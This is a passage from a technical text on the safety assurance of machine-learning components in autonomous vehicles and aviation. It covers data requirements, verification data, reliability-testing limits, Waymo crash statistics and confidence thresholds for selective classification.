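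Verification then tests the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen. In the example, this includes finding how much fog it takes to push the score below 0.90. In the final stage, the team repeats the verification on the car's computer. The model there may differ from the one that passed, because the computer runs a lighter software library that stores the model's parameters at lower precision. The team may have to return to an earlier stage at any point. If the detector often fails in bright sunlight, for instance, the developers may have to collect more sunlit images.

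### Four criteria for the data

AMLAS groups data requirements under four criteria. Relevance is how well the data match the system and environment in which the model will work. Completeness is how fully they cover the conditions in the robustness requirements. Accuracy concerns errors in collecting, processing and labelling the data. Balance is how the samples are distributed among classes, such as types of road sign, or among features, such as lighting.

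Requirements under these headings are not always checkable. For example, one stop-sign requirement is that images be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's own camera, which does not specify anything a tester could measure. The requirements below, for a pedestrian detector at night, are more specific, though their figures are illustrative.

| Criterion | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
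| Relevance | All night images shall come from the production camera, mounted as on the car, with production headlights | Compare the recording log with the vehicle specification |
| Completeness | The data shall include at least 500 different pedestrians for each combination of three lighting conditions, three weather conditions and three distance bands | Count the pedestrians in each of the 27 combinations |
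| Accuracy | Labels shall omit at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and place the edge nearest the road within 10 cm | Compare a random sample with thermal-camera and laser measurements |
| Balance | Pedestrians in dark clothing shall make up at least half of those in each lighting condition | Count by clothing and lighting |

The completeness requirement is based on the number of pedestrians because the number of frames would be misleading. At 100 frames per second, one person filmed for five seconds would supply 500 almost identical images.

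Data requirements, like robustness requirements, have to account for many combinations of conditions. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* gives the example of a road-sign detector with 16,856 combinations of sign, time of day, weather and obstruction. A systematic check might find that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The team then has to collect data for that case or explain why its absence is acceptable. In Paterson and colleagues' example, too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. This improves completeness but could reduce relevance, because simulated rain may not affect an image the way real rain does.

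A balanced dataset may not match the real world. The AMLAS guidance cites DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 percent of the training data came from men. Such data might accurately reflect the hospitals that supplied them but include too few women for the model to perform well on women. Developers also need to check combinations of features, not just count each feature separately. If every night-time pedestrian in the data stands under a street lamp, the detector may learn to detect the lamp, much as the bear classifier learned to detect snow.

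Paterson and colleagues consider it an open question how to justify the four criteria from a safety perspective. For example, a tester can easily check that there are 500 pedestrians in each combination in the table above, but nothing in the table shows that 500 are enough.

### Learning curves and the amount of data

Finding 3-4 of the National Academies report calls for developers to specify the amount of training data and the "dimensions of variability" the data must cover, such as lighting or a pedestrian's posture. To estimate the amount, a team collects an exploratory data set, trains the model on larger and larger portions of it, and plots accuracy against the number of examples. This learning curve often follows a regular scaling law, so the team can extend it to estimate how much data a given accuracy would require.

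Suppose a detector misses 8 percent of night-time pedestrians after training on 10,000 examples, and 4 percent after training on 40,000. If every fourfold increase in data continues to halve the miss rate, reaching 1 percent will take 640,000 examples, and reaching 0.01 percent will take 6.4 billion. Adding a second sensor or slowing the car down becomes cheaper long before that. The National Academies treat the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the error rate, and the cost and complexity of mitigating errors elsewhere in the system.

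A learning curve also shows when more data will stop helping. Some errors come from sensor noise, inconsistent labels or pedestrians hidden behind parked vans, and collecting more similar images will not remove them. If the curve flattens at a miss rate of 2 percent, the team needs better sensors or labels, or a different model.

The extrapolation holds only for the mix of cases in the exploratory data. An overall curve can keep improving while performance in fog stays poor, so each important condition needs its own curve. Developers also have to know which conditions to plot. The National Academies recommend combining statistical analysis of the collected data with a separate analysis of the operating domain, and say that existing tools for this are inadequate. Statistical analysis can reveal unexpected variation among the pedestrians in the data, but not a kind of pedestrian that nobody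 recorded.

### Label error

Better labels can reduce errors without more images. The AMLAS guidance cites a study of retinal scans by Krause and colleagues in which three specialists labeled the images. The same model made 30 percent fewer errors when the specialists adjudicated each case than when their majority vote set the label.

Label errors also limit what a test can measure. If 1 percent of the test labels are wrong, a perfect detector will appear to make errors 1 percent of the time. Mistakes that the labels and the model share are worse, because they make the model look better than it is. For example, a person labelling a night-time image may overlook the same dark figure that the detector misses, and the test then counts the miss as a correct result.

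The AMLAS guidance suggests checks such as requiring at least three people to agree on a label, having experts review samples, and using diverse data sources. Agreement among three people does little good if the figure is invisible in the image they all see. For the night-time detector, a thermal camera recording the same scene would be a better check because it does not depend on visible light.

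### Separate data and separate teams

AMLAS requires three data sets: development data, internal test data and verification data. Developers use the development data to train models and tune their settings. Machine-learning practitioners call the part used for tuning "validation data", although in safety engineering validation means checking that a system suits its purpose. Developers use the internal test data to compare candidate models. The verification data are used only after the developers consider a model ready for release.

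The verification data must be hidden from the developers because they could otherwise fix individual failures without fixing the underlying weakness. If they learn that the detector missed a particular cyclist in the rain, they can add that image to the training data and produce a model that detects him but may still miss other cyclists in the rain. The training and verification data must also not overlap in content, even if they share no files. If alternate frames from one drive are split between the two sets, almost every scene used for verification will also be in the training data.

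The National Academies recommend a separate verification team that sets its own data requirements and has its own data managers. If the developers forget wheelchair users and also write the requirements for the verification data, wheelchair users will probably be missing from both the development and verification sets. Hiding the verification data from the developers would not catch this mistake.

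Paterson and colleagues want the verification team to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, so the verification data should contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than normal driving does. This makes the test more likely to find weaknesses, but the overall error rate will usually be higher than on the road. A team can convert one rate into the other only if it knows how common each condition is.

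For this reason, Paterson and colleagues do not require verification data to be balanced or complete, but their safety argument template applies all four criteria to all three data sets. A team following AMLAS would do better to write separate requirements for the verification data.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as all the actions needed to ensure, with sufficient confidence, that developers find and correct errors in the learning process so that the component performs as required. The latest version is in Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI concept paper, a non-binding draft published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, where a model learns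 by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, and it also covers operations with no human present (EASA, 2026).

The draft adds a second V to the conventional V-shaped development process, making a W. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, explains that the first V covers the data and knowledge that shape the model, and the second covers its implementation. Developers therefore verify the model after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware. The second check serves the same purpose as the repeated tests on the car's computer in AMLAS.

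According to the blog post, EASA uses a description of the operating conditions as a "proxy" for the line-by-line traceability that a trained model lacks. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system its operational domain, and uses the term operational design domain (ODD) only for a more detailed description of the conditions for the learned part. If the operational domain includes night flights, for example, the ODD might specify a range of light levels at the camera and how often each occurs. Werner and colleagues explain that developers use these ranges to set data requirements and then check that the data are complete and representative.

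This is a weaker check than tracing a requirement to the code that implements it, which explains why the system behaves as it does. Showing that an input was within the ODD establishes only that the model was supposed to handle it.

Developers also need ways to measure whether data are complete and whether a model generalises. The European Union funded a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find them. EASA (2024) reports that Airbus Protect, Numalis and the French metrology laboratory LNE studied data representativeness, guarantees of generalisation, and the robustness of models and learning algorithms. They evaluated complex aviation use cases, identified and assessed some methods and tools, and proposed a practical development pipeline based on the W. EASA used the early findings in Issue 02 of its concept paper. But Werner and colleagues, working from Issue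 02, note that EASA still does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. Two developers could therefore measure completeness differently and both claim to have met the same objective.

A standard measure of robustness, for example, is hard to choose. Formal verification can sometimes prove that small changes to an input will not change a model's output. Paterson and colleagues report that these proofs do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry, and that the changes they cover may have no clear meaning in the real world. A proof about tiny changes in pixel values does not show that the detector works in fog.

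### Diligence and failure rates

A team can meet every data requirement, hold out its verification data and log every decision, and its detector may still miss one pedestrian in a hundred. Critics can fairly object that process evidence shows diligence but does not establish a failure rate. The same objection applies to conventional software, but its safety record in commercial aviation helps answer it, and learned components do not yet have a comparable record.

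One argument for data requirements is that they target systematic failures that a random sample may miss. Suppose that one in 10,000 night-time pedestrians uses a wheelchair and that the detector misses all of them. A random test sample of 20,000 night-time pedestrians would contain two wheelchair users on average, and about 14 percent of such samples would contain none. Missing two would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall miss rate. A requirement to include 500 wheelchair users in the verification data would make the failure obvious.

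This reply is sound for conditions that someone has listed. For other conditions, the National Academies' Finding 3-7 describes a serious limitation. Detecting unfamiliar objects and conditions outside the operating domain relies on the training data varying in every important way that such cases will, and developers cannot check whether it does before deployment. A random sample of real driving at least has a chance of including a condition that nobody listed, so the two approaches complement each other.

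The National Academies suggest having several teams write requirements independently and treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is useful evidence if the teams have different backgrounds and sources. If they all learned from the same accident reports and public data sets, they may agree because they have overlooked the same things.

There is little evidence so far that following the whole process makes components safer. Paterson and colleagues cite applications of AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to the "AI Clinician", which recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. These show that teams can apply the method and build a safety case with it, but they do not compare the failure rates of components developed with and without it. The York researchers are conducting further case studies, which will provide qualitative insights. In another application,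 to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, deployment revealed hazardous conditions that the team had not identified during design. One was a correct diagnosis with a tissue map that marked too little of the tissue.

The evidence for individual steps is better. In the retinal study, measured errors fell after the labelling was changed, and the wheelchair example shows that a completeness requirement can expose a failure that an ordinary sample would probably miss. A developer can use such evidence to argue that testing would have revealed a particular weakness, but cannot calculate failures per hour from it.

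## What testing can and cannot show

A developer who cannot calculate a failure rate from the training process can try to measure it by running the finished system and counting failures. This works well for common errors, but the most dangerous failures must be so rare that a test long enough to measure their rate is usually impossible.

### How long a test without failures must run

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Testers want a system that only just misses the requirement to have a small chance, α, of passing. Setting e^(−λT) equal to α gives the test time:

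T = −ln(α) / λ

At 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. Showing that a system meets the York lane-centring requirement of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour therefore takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving without a failure. That is about 34,000 years for one vehicle, or 3.4 years for 10,000 vehicles driving continuously.

Some requirements limit failures per case instead of per hour. If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p cases without a failure. Testing Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for failing to confirm a "no entry" sign would take about 15,000 taxi operations without a miss, which is feasible. Testing the York limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence of 143 frames would take 5 billion independent sequences. Sequences recorded in the same bank of fog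 are not independent, so even a long drive through it counts as little more than one.

A single failure makes the test much longer. The table gives the test hours needed to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95 percent confidence, for different numbers of failures.

| Failures observed | Hours needed | Years for one vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 × 10⁸ | 54,000 |
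| 2 | 6.3 × 10⁸ | 72,000 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 193,000 |

One failure in 3 × 10⁸ hours raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 10⁻⁸ to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testers cannot simply extend a failed test until it passes. If they plan for zero failures but extend the test to 4.7 × 10⁸ hours after seeing one, a system exactly at the limit has a 7.6 percent chance of passing overall, not 5 percent. Even a system ten times better than required has a 26 percent chance of failing the original test, because it may fail at least once in 3 × 10⁸ hours.

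All of this assumes that the test conditions occur in the same proportions as in real use, that the system does not change during the test, and that testers notice every failure.

### Why cleverer testing did not remove the limit

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), argues that measuring such rates is infeasible. It considers a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. If the system only just meets that target, 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure.

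Butler and Finelli then asked whether debugging data could shorten the testing time. Reliability growth models use the times between failures during debugging to predict the failure rate of the corrected program. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They assumed that this trend would continue indefinitely. At ten inputs per second, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the flight target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

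Testing faster than real time helps only systems that receive few inputs. If a system gets one input a day and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's target takes 1.3 years. If it gets ten inputs a second, meeting the target at the same testing speed takes more than a million years. An emergency shutdown system, which acts only on rare demands, therefore benefits far more from faster testing than a system that processes 100 camera frames a second. Testers must also decide whether each output was right, which for a learned detector means labelling the images.

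Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same limit by asking how confident an observer should be in a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should therefore give even odds to another 1,000 and be 95 percent confident of only the next 53. To expect a median of 10⁹ further hours before the first failure, the observer must already have seen the program run for 10⁹ hours without failing.

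An observer who starts with a strong belief in the program needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a developer's record could justify such a belief. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the probability that the next system succeeds is 11/12. The remaining 8 percent chance of failure is far too high to support a claim of one failure in a hundred million hours.

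Both arguments consider only the software's observable inputs and outputs, so they apply equally to a trained network. Neither sets a universal limit. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who credited them with a fixed threshold such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The reliability claim a developer can support depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

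*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years to collect.

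The test distance needed to show that a car is safer than a human driver depends heavily on how much safer it is. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20 percent improvement. The same type of calculation gives about 500 million miles for a car that halves the death rate. But only about three deaths would be expected over that distance, and the calculation uses a normal approximation that the 2020 paper rightly criticises as inaccurate for such small counts.

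### Starting from prior confidence

No developer puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. Conservative Bayesian inference gives credit for earlier evidence without asking an assessor to state a complete prior distribution. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering target ε, which is lower than the required rate λ. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. For a test without failures, the worst case is that the system only just meets ε with probability θ, and otherwise only just misses λ. After T hours, the confidence that the rate is below λ is then at least

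θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−λT)]

Suppose the assessor is 90 percent confident that a car meets a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the requirement is 10⁻⁸. Reaching 95 percent confidence in the requirement would take 8.3 × 10⁷ hours of faultless testing, or about 9,500 years for one car. This is a quarter of the earlier figure but still far too long to be practical. A million hours of faultless testing would raise the confidence only from 90 to 90.1 percent.

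The method is more useful for less demanding claims. An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence that a car is one-tenth as deadly as a human driver needs about 76 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that it is no deadlier, compared with RAND's 275 million. If the assessor starts with 50 percent confidence, the method doesn't reduce the mileage. If a death occurs, the worst case may be that all the prior confidence was in a failure rate of zero, which the death has disproved. The assessor then also has to argue for a lower bound on the failure rate.

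*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), from City, University of London, addresses the same problem as RAND. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the City researchers defends the approach as more realistic than RAND's, since nobody would build a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The researcher concedes that roads and software change, although the statistics assume they don't. Still, a claim that fails even under those ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic. It remains unclear what would justify the 90 percent. For a learned component, much of the support would have to come from evidence about data and training, which has no established link to a failure rate.

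### Weighting situations by exposure

Random driving tests the car mostly in situations it handles easily. In scenario-based testing, testers instead stage the difficult situations and weight the results by how often each one occurs. If situation i arises wᵢ times per hour and the car fails in it a fraction pᵢ of the time, the overall failure rate per hour is the sum of wᵢpᵢ.

Suppose a truck ahead drops its load once in 100,000 hours of driving. For this situation to contribute less than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the car must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such events. Testers can support that claim by staging 3,000 events without a failure, whereas meeting 3,000 in ordinary driving would take 3 × 10⁸ hours. Staging has less of an advantage when several situations share the 10⁻⁸ limit. With 100 equally common situations, each is allowed a hundredth of the limit and needs 300,000 staged events.

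The weights must match how often each situation occurs. If a dropped load is ten times more common than assumed, the risk from it is ten times higher too. Staged events must resemble real ones, and the list must contain every situation that matters. The method doesn't help with uneventful motorway driving, which makes up most driving hours and has a weight close to one.

*CUBICS*, published by Herd, Kelly and Trapp in August 2026, builds an estimate of this kind for a single learned component and tracks how much evidence supports each part. For each situation, the method counts successes and failures and converts them into an estimated success rate and an uncertainty. With no prior preference, the estimate is (successes + 1)/(trials + 2) and the uncertainty is 2/(trials + 2). When the system cannot identify the situation with certainty, the method splits the evidence among the possibilities.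 If a failure occurs when it is 80 percent likely to be raining, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to rain and 0.2 to dry weather.

In a synthetic trial, the researchers gave eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day known failure rates and simulated 5,000 operating cycles. The estimates converged on the true rates but stayed less certain for the rarer combinations. This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, since the simulation was built on them. The researchers then trained YOLOv12, an object detector, on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 annotated driving images, and counted how many of the people in the 10,000 validation images the detector found.

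| Situation | People labelled | People found | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure does not show the sharp drop in recall in fog. When *CUBICS* combines the separate estimates, the overall recall is again 0.653 but with 21 times the uncertainty, because the method also accounts for limited evidence in some situations and uncertainty about how often each occurs. *CUBICS* treats recall in fog as apparently adequate but in need of more testing, which understates the problem. If detections are independent, a detector with a true recall of 0.65 would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 trials. Even this small sample is good evidence of a weakness,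 although the 22 people may come from only a few images.

Mislabelled conditions can produce overconfidence, although the developers conclude that such errors do not and that they mainly blur the differences between situations. By the developers' own formulas, wrongly labelling 1 percent of the clear-daylight results as fog would raise the estimated recall in fog from 0.25 to about 0.51 and cut the uncertainty of that estimate by almost two thirds.

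*CUBICS* also counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as one in front of the car, gives old evidence as much weight as new, and cannot account for situations that are not on its list. In a realistic ODD, most situations would have as little data as fog does. The method shows where to improve or restrict a detector that misses a third of the people in its test images, but it does not make 10⁻⁸ easier to reach.

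### Simulation and importance sampling

Simulation can supply the missing hours. A thousand machines, each simulating traffic at 100 times real speed, would cover 3 × 10⁸ hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible. They argued that the doubt then concerns the test harness, which feeds inputs to the system, and the oracle, which decides whether each output is correct.

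Doubt about the simulator's accuracy limits how low a failure rate simulation can demonstrate, and running more simulation does not remove that limit. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator omits something important, such as glare from a wet road, and that the car would fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour in that case. The expected failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the requirement, however many hours the simulator runs. Only comparison with real driving can reduce the 1 percent, and real driving contains few examples of the rare events that developers need the simulator to test.

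Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure probability with fewer simulated runs. Testers sample dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correct the estimate by multiplying each failure by the ratio of its real probability to its probability in the test. Suppose a car fails only when low sun, a worn marking and a sharp bend coincide, and each is independently present in 1 percent of cases. The true failure probability is one in a million, and estimating it to within about 10 percent by ordinary sampling takes 100 million runs. If the simulator instead includes each condition half of the time, one run in eight fails. Each failure then gets a weight of 8 × 10⁻⁶, and about 700 runs give the same precision.

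Testers had to know what makes the car fail before they could choose those three conditions. If the car also fails on wet leaves, and the altered sampling rarely produces wet leaves, the estimate will be too low. The calculated margin of error will probably be misleadingly small, because it reflects only the failures that turned up. The correction also requires the real probability of each combination of conditions. If low sun and worn markings tend to occur on the same roads, multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong answer.

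### Proofs about small networks

A proof can cover every input in a stated range without sampling. For example, a small network might set the braking force from two numbers, the distance to an obstacle and the closing speed. An engineer can require full braking whenever the distance is shorter than a given stopping distance. In many networks, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the network is linear as long as the same units are active. A verification program can divide the input range into regions where the network is linear and check the worst output in each. In the worst case, the number of regions doubles with every added unit, but practical tools rule out many regions at once.

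Formal proof is not feasible for large perception networks, because their tasks lack a formal specification and proofs about pixel changes do not scale to them. The National Academies conclude that verifying such networks has to rely on testing. The braking proof is still useful, but it assumes that the distance is correct, and in a camera-based car a perception network estimates that distance.

Proofs have limits even for conventional programs. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof may contain a mistake, and that the formal description it relies on may not match the real product and its surroundings. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They also suggested treating proofs and good practice as evidence that a program might contain no faults at all, which could support a strong claim without a long test.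 That argument may work for a small controller, but it cannot work for a pedestrian detector with a known error rate.

### What fleet mileage can resolve

Since RAND's study, one company, Waymo, has driven far enough to test part of RAND's argument. The newest peer-reviewed comparison of its taxis with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction of the eleven crash types relative to human drivers. Waymo also had significantly fewer single-vehicle injury crashes. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found 80 percent fewer injury crashes.

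The outcomes such a record can resolve depend on how many of each a human-driven fleet would have had over the same distance. The table below uses RAND's national rate for reported injuries and, for serious crashes, the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles that Waymo publishes for its own cities. For deaths, it uses a national rate between RAND's 1.09 per 100 million miles and the 1.34 that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives for 2022. The last column uses the roughly 271 million miles that Waymo reports up to June 2026, which are not part of the peer-reviewed study. The bottom row assumes failures at the York limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour and that car's speed of 31 metres per second.

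| Outcome | Expected in 56.7 million miles | Expected in 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Reported injuries | 44 | 209 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 12 | 57 |
| Deaths | 0.6 to 0.8 | 3.0 to 3.6 |
| Failures at the York limit | 0.008 | 0.04 |

Injuries are common enough for the 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed data to show a large reduction and to allow comparisons for some types of crash. Serious crashes are common enough for an overall comparison but not for one by type, since there is only about one for each of the eleven types. Deaths are too rare for either comparison, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about an even chance of driving that far without one.

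Waymo's later figures give a firmer result for serious crashes. The company reports 55 fewer than the human benchmark, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The reduction is at least 87 percent at 95 percent confidence, allowing for chance variation in the count of three but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo's 271 million miles almost equal the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, whoever was at fault. With one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, and with two, to 578 million.

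For common crashes, doubt now comes more from the comparison with human drivers than from limited mileage. An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in July 2026, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places, based on 64 crashes serious enough for a police report. The researchers had to judge which crashes qualified, and kept only 22 percent of the 736 they examined from all companies. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, and notes that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference.

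Quartz (2026) points out that these results apply to mapped city streets. The fleet's software also changed while the data were being collected, so the results apply to a new version only if the evidence remains valid after the update. They also describe complete vehicles. A low crash rate reflects the effect of every safeguard around the learned components, so it does not show how often the pedestrian detector was wrong. It is for regulators to decide whether matching or beating human drivers is safe enough.

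### Sharing the requirement with a safeguard

A fleet of 100 cars can complete 30,000 hours of testing in under two weeks. If no failure occurs, the test supports a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴ per hour. A requirement of 10⁻⁸ per hour is 10,000 times stricter. For rare and severe failures, testing the model alone cannot show that such a requirement is met, which is one reason engineers place mitigations around the model. If a separate safeguard catches 99 percent of the model's hazardous errors, the requirement allows the model to make them at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Supporting that rate takes 3 million hours of testing without a hazardous error, or 3.4 years for 100 cars.

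Multiplying failure rates in this way is safe only if the safeguard works as well on the model's errors as it does elsewhere. Butler and Finelli examined this problem in a system where three versions of a program vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, and the system runs once a second, the system fails at about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. For example, fog that makes one neural network miss a pedestrian in a camera image will probably make another miss her too.

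A long test of the combined system cannot establish independence either. In Butler and Finelli's example, two versions each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷, a thousand times the rate that independence implies. A tester who ran them for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure. Developers therefore have to measure the safeguard directly on the model's errors. By the 3/p rule, catching 300 hazardous errors out of 300 supports a catch rate of 99 percent. Testers can collect 300 errors much faster than they can drive 3 × 10⁸ hours, but they have to provoke most of those errors. The result holds only if the errors they collect resemble the ones that will occur on the road.

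## Confidence thresholds and declining to answer

The simplest safeguard to add is a threshold on the score that a classifier already attaches to each answer. The surrounding system can accept answers that score above the threshold and decline the rest, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system as a classifier paired with a function that decides, for each input, whether to answer. Two figures describe its performance: the answer rate, which is the share of cases it answers, and the error rate among those cases.

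A car might have a learned component that sorts objects lying on the road into harmless ones, such as plastic bags, and ones the car must avoid. The dangerous error is classifying a solid object as harmless. If the component declines to classify an object, the car can slow down and look again from closer range.

### Scores and calibration

The last layer of a typical classifier turns the network's raw outputs into scores that are positive and add up to 1, like probabilities. But a score of 0.99 does not mean the model is right 99 percent of the time. Developers compare the scores with how often the model is right on labelled cases they did not use for training, and fit a function that corrects the scores. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the raw outputs by one fitted number, which makes an overconfident model's scores less extreme.

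The National Academies conclude in Finding 3-5 that ML components need to provide calibrated representations of their uncertainty, so that the rest of the system can account for it when choosing an action. Suppose a component predicts with probability 0.99 that a pedestrian will walk to one of three places. It is well calibrated if such predictions are correct 99 percent of the time in actual use. Calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data have to match the conditions the component will encounter after deployment.

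The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers group the cases into bins by score and average the gap between score and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. Suppose 8,000 cases have an average score of 0.99 and the model gets 98 percent of them right, while 2,000 have an average score of 0.70 and it gets 60 percent right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028.

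A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not show that a confidence threshold will meet a safety requirement. An ECE of 0.01 is excellent by research standards, but it is ten times a 0.1 percent error limit. A model that scores every object 0.95 and is right 95 percent of the time has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. A threshold is useful only if errors score lower than correct answers, and a correction that keeps the scores in the same order, as temperature scaling does for two classes, cannot improve that ranking.

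### A worked threshold

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to state the trade-off. Developers can set the error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or set the answer rate and make as few errors as possible. Safety requirements normally set the error rate. Suppose the road-object classifier may be wrong on at most 0.1 percent of the objects it answers for, and the developers have 10,000 labelled objects. The table shows invented results for five thresholds, from none to very strict.

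| Objects answered | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound, threshold fixed in advance | 95% upper bound, best of 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 | 0.60% | 0.74% | 0.85% |
| 9,000 | 15 | 0.17% | 0.26% | 0.33% |
| 8,000 | 4 | 0.05% | 0.11% | 0.17% |
| 6,000 | 4 | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.23% |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.07% | 0.15% |

With 8,000 answers and 4 errors, the observed rate is half the limit. The upper bound is the error rate p at which 4 or fewer errors would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

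Σ C(8000, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, for i from 0 to 4

The bound is about 0.114 percent, so the test does not show that the classifier meets the requirement. With 3 errors, the bound would have been 0.097 percent and the classifier would have passed. A classifier whose true error rate is 0.05 percent has only a 43 percent chance of passing a test of this size. With 30,000 answered objects, that chance rises to about 92 percent.

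A stricter threshold does not necessarily help. If it cuts the number of answers from 8,000 to 6,000 and all 2,000 removed were correct, the observed error rate rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses this problem, where the error rate among answered cases can rise or fall as the threshold increases. Stricter thresholds also leave fewer answers to test, which widens the bound on the error rate.

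### Choosing the threshold on the same data

The first column of bounds holds only if the developers fixed the threshold before seeing the results. If they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that looked best, they probably kept one that did well by chance. A threshold that just misses the requirement has up to a 5 percent chance of passing a single test. If 20 such thresholds were tested independently, the chance that at least one passed would be up to 64 percent. Thresholds tested on the same objects give similar results, so the real figure is lower by an unknown amount.

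Developers can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5 percent by the number of thresholds and testing each at 0.25 percent. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that the bound then holds for whichever threshold they choose. In the example, the bound for 4 errors rises to 0.17 percent, and the classifier would need to classify all 8,000 objects correctly to pass. Alternatively, developers can choose the threshold on one data set and test it on another. This needs no correction as long as they don't adjust the threshold after a failed test and reuse the second set.

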